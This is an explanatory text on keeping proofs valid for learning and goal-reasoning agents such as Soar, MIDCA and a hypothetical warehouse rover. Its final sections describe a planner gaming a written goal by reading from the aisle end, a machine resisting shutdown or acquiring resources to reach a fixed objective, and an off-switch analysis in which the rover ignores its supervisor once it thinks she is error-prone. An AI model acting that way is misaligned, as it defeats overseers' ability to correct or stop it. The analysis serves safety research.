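An assurance case describes the rover as it was when engineers examined it. If the rover later learns a new rule, the earlier proof may no longer apply, even if nothing in the store has changed. The third premise of the argument for readable agents is that the rules and goals stay as they were when people examined them, and the fourth is that the goals are the right ones. A machine with fixed rules and goals meets the third premise automatically, but it can't improve with experience or set itself a new task when something unexpected happens.

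### How Soar learns a rule

Soar learns rules by *chunking*. When the rover settles a tie between two waypoints in a substate, the result is a preference such as "7 is better than 12". With chunking switched on, Soar also turns the reasoning behind that preference into a permanent rule. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of its documentation, describes a process that comes down to four steps:

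1. Soar detects that a rule in the substate has produced a result for the state above.
2. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts they tested in the state above. These become the conditions of the new rule.
3. It replaces particular items, such as waypoint 7, with variables wherever the original rules would have accepted other items. It keeps limits such as "below 120".
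4. It adds the new rule to the agent's rule memory immediately.

When a similar choice comes up again, the new rule settles it in one step, without an impasse. A single rule can replace hundreds of rule firings. Better generalisation in step 3 also means fewer rules. An arithmetic agent learned 1,263 narrow rules under an older version of Soar and eight general ones under a newer version.

A learned rule is *correct* if it always gives the same result as the original reasoning would have. It is *over-general* if it can apply where that reasoning would never have occurred. If all the new rules are correct, the rover makes the same choices faster, so a proof about which waypoint it chooses should still hold, but an over-general rule can invalidate the proof.

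### A new rule that breaks an old proof

Suppose the rover is at waypoint 6, and waypoints 7 and 12 both need a reading. Engineers have written three rules for the substate:

- If a person is in the aisle to a waypoint, mark that waypoint "occupied".
- If only one of the waypoints is marked "occupied", prefer the other.
- If neither is marked "occupied", prefer the nearer one.

The engineers have proved that if the rover believes there is a person in one aisle and nobody in the other, it never chooses the aisle with the person.

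On Monday both aisles are empty. The third rule fires, the rover prefers waypoint 7 because it is nearer, and Soar builds a new rule. The new rule includes the distances, which Soar can trace to the main state. No rule fired to produce the absence of "occupied" marks in the substate, so Soar can't trace that condition and drops it. The rule it learns is "if two waypoints tie, prefer the nearer one".

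On Tuesday a worker is standing in the aisle to 7. The rover believes this, and its original rules would send it to 12. But the new rule settles the tie at once, so the substate never opens and the rules about people never run. The rover sets off towards the worker. All its beliefs are true and all its original rules are still in memory, yet it has violated the property the engineers proved.

The engineers could have avoided this by making the third rule check the main state directly for people in the aisles, because Soar can include that kind of check in a learned rule. They could also have set Soar to reject any rule whose derivation relied on something missing from the substate. However, some agents test for missing items so often that this filter stops them from learning anything. Version 9.6.0 had no other optional filter of this kind, although Soar's documentation lists several other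 causes of incorrect rules. For example, if the rover fetches the distances from its long-term map directly into the substate, the new rule leaves them out and could keep favouring 7 after somebody has corrected the map.

### Agents that give themselves new goals

Chunking changes how an agent pursues its goals. In *goal reasoning*, the goals themselves change. A common design is *goal-driven autonomy*, which McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, break down into detecting discrepancies, explaining them, forming goals and ranking those goals. In the drum store it might work like this:

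- *Expectation:* after driving for 20 seconds, the rover will be at waypoint 7.
- *Discrepancy:* its wheels have turned, but it has hardly moved.
- *Explanation:* there is liquid on the floor.
- *New goal:* report a possible leak.
- *Choice among goals:* report the leak first, then resume the patrol.

The explanation largely determines the goal. If the rover blamed a worn tyre instead, it would go for repairs and leave the leak unreported.

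Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, tested this approach in an architecture called MIDCA. Their simulated agent builds houses from blocks while a hidden arsonist sets the blocks on fire. A simple agent would only put out each fire. MIDCA also matches the fire to a stored pattern in which somebody lit it, then looks for a cause it can remove, either the arsonist or the device that lights the fires. It chooses the arsonist and adopts the goal of catching him.

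Under certain conditions, this agent did better than a less flexible one. But Paisner and colleagues note that poor safety conditions can also cause fires, in which case the agent would search for someone who doesn't exist. The agent also had a perfect view of the blocks, whereas a real robot may detect a discrepancy only because its sensor is dirty.

A newer system shows the drawbacks of a self-generated goal more clearly. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) simulates a boat that collects 18 tsunami survivors from the coasts of nine islands. It carries two at a time, and waves can wash them overboard. When the boat unloads at its base, it compares the number of people it delivers with the number it expected to have on board. If some are missing, one version forms the goal of searching the last area again, while the other continues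 its survey.

The team ran 100 simulations for each setting. With unlimited time, the boat that went back to pursue its new goal saved many more people whenever waves covered at least 10% of the grid, but its missions took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions saved almost the same share of people, and going back gave a small advantage only when waves covered 30% or 40% of the grid.

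It also makes the boat harder to predict. The boat keeps its goals in a stack and switches as soon as a new one is added on top, so an observer can reliably predict its behavior from its current goal only until the next surprise. To predict further ahead, the observer has to know which events count as surprises and which goal follows from each.

But the designers wrote the boat's recovery goal and the condition that triggers it in advance, so a model checker could in principle include both. This also limits how well the boat can handle unforeseen situations. If it can't find a plan for its goal and no other goal fits, it waits until something changes. An agent that could compose entirely new goals might cope with more situations, but engineers would have no list of goals to check.

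### Can a planner do the same job?

ARTUE, an early goal-driven agent, controlled a ship in a naval simulation. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) concluded that each of ARTUE's components was necessary. McKenney and Ruml disagree, arguing that other agents may not need a component just because one agent fails without it, as not every engine needs a carburettor.

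Their alternative is a planner whose only goal is to minimise its total penalty. It controls a ship that protects cargo vessels from hidden submarines. Each move adds a penalty of 1, a hit on a cargo vessel adds 20 and the vessel's destruction adds 80. Before each move, the planner generates 30 versions of the world that fit its observations, plans in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average penalty. In 200 random worlds, it did better than ships that followed fixed patrols or responded to attacks. It also began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal.

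This is good evidence that an agent can adapt without a separate goal reasoner, at least on a small grid. McKenney and Ruml compared the planner only with simpler strategies, so their results do not show whether it beats ARTUE. The planner is also harder to interpret than a goal reasoner. A goal reasoner could log "goal: protect cargo vessel 2", but this planner has only costs and imagined worlds, so an inspector would have to infer from its movements that it was patrolling.

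### Learned parts inside a BDI agent

Machine learning can also replace parts of an agent that engineers once wrote by hand. Agiollo and Omicini classify such systems by whether the learned component handles beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. How much a learned component weakens a proof depends on where it goes:

- *Beliefs.* A network turns camera images into statements such as "the aisle is blocked". A proof that covers every combination of such statements still holds, although more of them may be false.
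- *Desires and intentions.* A network suggests goals or chooses between them. If it can only pick from a fixed list, the checker can allow any choice. The proof then covers what the agent must never do, but it can't show that the agent chooses well.
- *Actions.* If a network writes the steps of a plan, the checker has no fixed plan library to search, just as when a language model makes the decisions.

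A network that stops learning before deployment may be impossible to interpret, but at least it stays the same. If it keeps learning after deployment, even extensive tests done beforehand cover only an earlier version of it.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can write rules that people can read, and *NL2GenSym* provides evidence of how well they work. Its task is a family of puzzles, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. One language model writes Soar rules from a description of the puzzle, and Soar runs them. A second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the process repeats. The team tried 100 puzzles, of which 25 were easy and 30 were hard:

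| Source of the rules | All puzzles solved | Easy | Hard | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules written by people | 84% | 100% | 46.7% | 27,019 |
| Gemini, one attempt with an example | 55% | 76% | 20% | 20,344 |
| Qwen, one attempt with an example | 66% | 84% | 46.7% | 20,670 |
| Gemini, repeated improvement | 86% | 96% | 76.7% | 14 |
| Qwen, repeated improvement | 91% | 96% | 86.7% | 16 |

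Without an example, neither model solved any puzzles in one attempt. Feedback from running the rules was therefore essential, and the Gemini model that received it was smaller than the one that had only one attempt. The team deliberately left the hand-written rules unoptimised, which makes the large reduction in decision cycles less impressive.

A new rule set can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled reliably, which matters for safety. In every group except the hard one, the hand-written rules solved all the puzzles, whereas the improved machine-written rules failed on 4% to 20% of them.

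One of the machine-written strategies forbids any move that returns the jugs to an earlier state. This works well in the puzzle because it keeps the agent from repeating the same moves in a loop. A similar rule might forbid the rover to drive through waypoints it has already visited. That would shorten its patrol but could leave it stuck at the far end of the store. The rule would still pass a test that ended at the last reading, before the rover had to return. Running a rule shows only that it worked in the cases tested, whereas a proof would also have to cover the return trip.

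### Freeze, confine or check

The simplest way to keep a proof valid is to switch learning off. Soar has learning off by default. Rueß wrote in 2022 that learning during operation was still impossible for safety-related applications. Engineers can let the rover learn in simulation, switch learning off, and then verify it with all the rules it learned.

The machine can't adapt once its rules are frozen. Rueß's copilot, for example, couldn't relearn to fly a damaged aircraft. The goals of an agent like the rescue boat can still change under frozen rules, so a proof about such an agent has to include the rules that create its goals.

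Engineers can also confine learning to parts of the agent where mistakes do little harm. In Soar, they can mark the states in which the agent may learn. The rover might learn how to position its detector but not how to choose an aisle. A guard outside the agent can block unsafe commands, whatever the agent has learned.

*R-HTN* (2026) builds such limits into the agent's planning. The agent checks whether it is in a forbidden "red zone" or will enter one within its next few actions. If so, it looks for a different plan that avoids the zone and still achieves the user's goal. The approach depends on setting the right limits and looking far enough ahead.

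Confinement gives no assurance about what the agent does within its limits. On Tuesday, a guard would have stopped the rover before it reached the worker, but the rover would still have chosen the wrong aisle and might have waited there until its battery ran low.

Engineers can instead check each new rule before the agent uses it. Soar can pause after learning a rule and show which rule firings led to it. If the engineers had rerun their proof on Monday evening, it would have failed and they would have found the bad rule.

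This takes time, and someone may have to be available to approve the rule. The longest satellite check described earlier took more than an hour. The rover can follow its old rules in the meantime. That is acceptable if the new rule only offers a shorter route, but not if the rover needs it in an emergency. Eight general rules are quicker to review than 1,263 narrow ones, but each general rule covers more situations and needs more thought.

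Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that such checking has to continue throughout a system's life. The system must meet its requirements before, during and after every change. Problems during the change are easy to overlook. For example, if the rover switches to a new way of storing readings just after taking one, it could lose that reading even though both methods work.

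One advantage of checking during operation is that some information the designers lacked is now available. For example, a full patrol of 12 waypoints has 531,441 possible combinations of readings, but only 81 remain after the rover has taken eight readings. This makes the check much smaller, but its result covers only the rest of that patrol.

The drum-store rover has little to learn, so freezing its rules is probably best. The copilot needs more flexibility. In an emergency, it could try a new skill under a guard, and engineers could check that skill before making it permanent.

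### A precise goal can still be wrong

All three remedies protect rules and limits that people have approved, but people can approve the wrong goal. Suppose the rover's goal is to have a reading from every waypoint by 5 p.m. Engineers define this as having 12 numbers in memory, each recorded before 5 p.m. They prove that the rover meets this definition whenever the aisles are clear and the battery lasts.

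A more capable planner might discover that the detector also returns a number when it is at the end of the aisle. It could then collect all 12 numbers without going near the drums. The proof would still hold, because it shows only that the program meets the written goal, not that it does what the supervisor wanted.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that such mistakes become more dangerous as machines become more capable. Rueß takes from Russell the warning that a capable machine with a fixed objective will defend itself against interference. Such a machine can also be expected to acquire resources to ensure that it succeeds.

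A machine can resist being switched off without fearing it. If the supervisor stops the rover at waypoint 9, it can't get readings from waypoints 10, 11 and 12, so preventing her from stopping it would help it reach its goal. If she is stopping it because the goal is wrong, its resistance would also prevent her from correcting the mistake.

Goal reasoning is one way this could happen. MIDCA traced the fires to a person and adopted the goal of removing him. A rover that treated every unexpected stop as a discrepancy could trace it to the supervisor in the same way. MIDCA could pursue its goal only because its designers had given it an "apprehend" action. The simulated rover can only move and inspect, so Russell's objection has little force against it. The objection is much more serious for a machine that can combine many kinds of action in ways its designers did not foresee.

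### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell replies that the machine should try to do what people want instead of pursuing a fixed objective. It should begin uncertain about what they want and treat their instructions and behaviour as evidence. If the supervisor reaches for the stop button, the rover should conclude that it has probably misunderstood something.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised this idea in 2017 as the *off-switch game*. In a simple version, the rover believes there is a 70% chance that continuing is worth 10 points to the supervisor and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

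- *Continue regardless:* 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points.
- *Switch itself off:* 0 points.
- *Let her decide:* if she always judges correctly, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points.

The rover therefore leaves the button alone, because by its own estimate this gives her the best result.

But the supervisor can make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 7 − 10*e* points, so the rover does better by ignoring her once *e* exceeds 30%. If the rover becomes 95% sure that continuing is good, it stops deferring once *e* exceeds 5%. In this example, the rover defers only while it estimates that she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

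As the rover becomes more confident about the objective, it has less reason to obey, which is dangerous if its confidence is misplaced. If the true objective is not among the possibilities it considers, further evidence may make it more certain of a wrong one.

Inferring people's wishes from their behaviour is also difficult, because they act out of habit and don't always explain themselves. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a simple system that learns from correction. When a trainer suggests a different goal, the system creates an exception based on how the new case differs from an earlier one. Suppose the supervisor redirects the rover from 7 to 12 because visitors are in the aisle, but the only recorded difference from the earlier case is a lower battery charge. The rover could learn to prefer 12 whenever its battery is low. The wishes of people other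 than the supervisor also matter.

Uncertainty about the goal makes verification harder too. Engineers would have to check both how the rover revises its estimate of what people want and how it acts on that estimate. The stop button is safer as a circuit that cuts power to the wheels regardless of the rover's estimate. That works in a drum store, where a stationary rover is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the copilot needs a safe way to hand over control, and in a smoke-filled cockpit there may be nobody able to take it.
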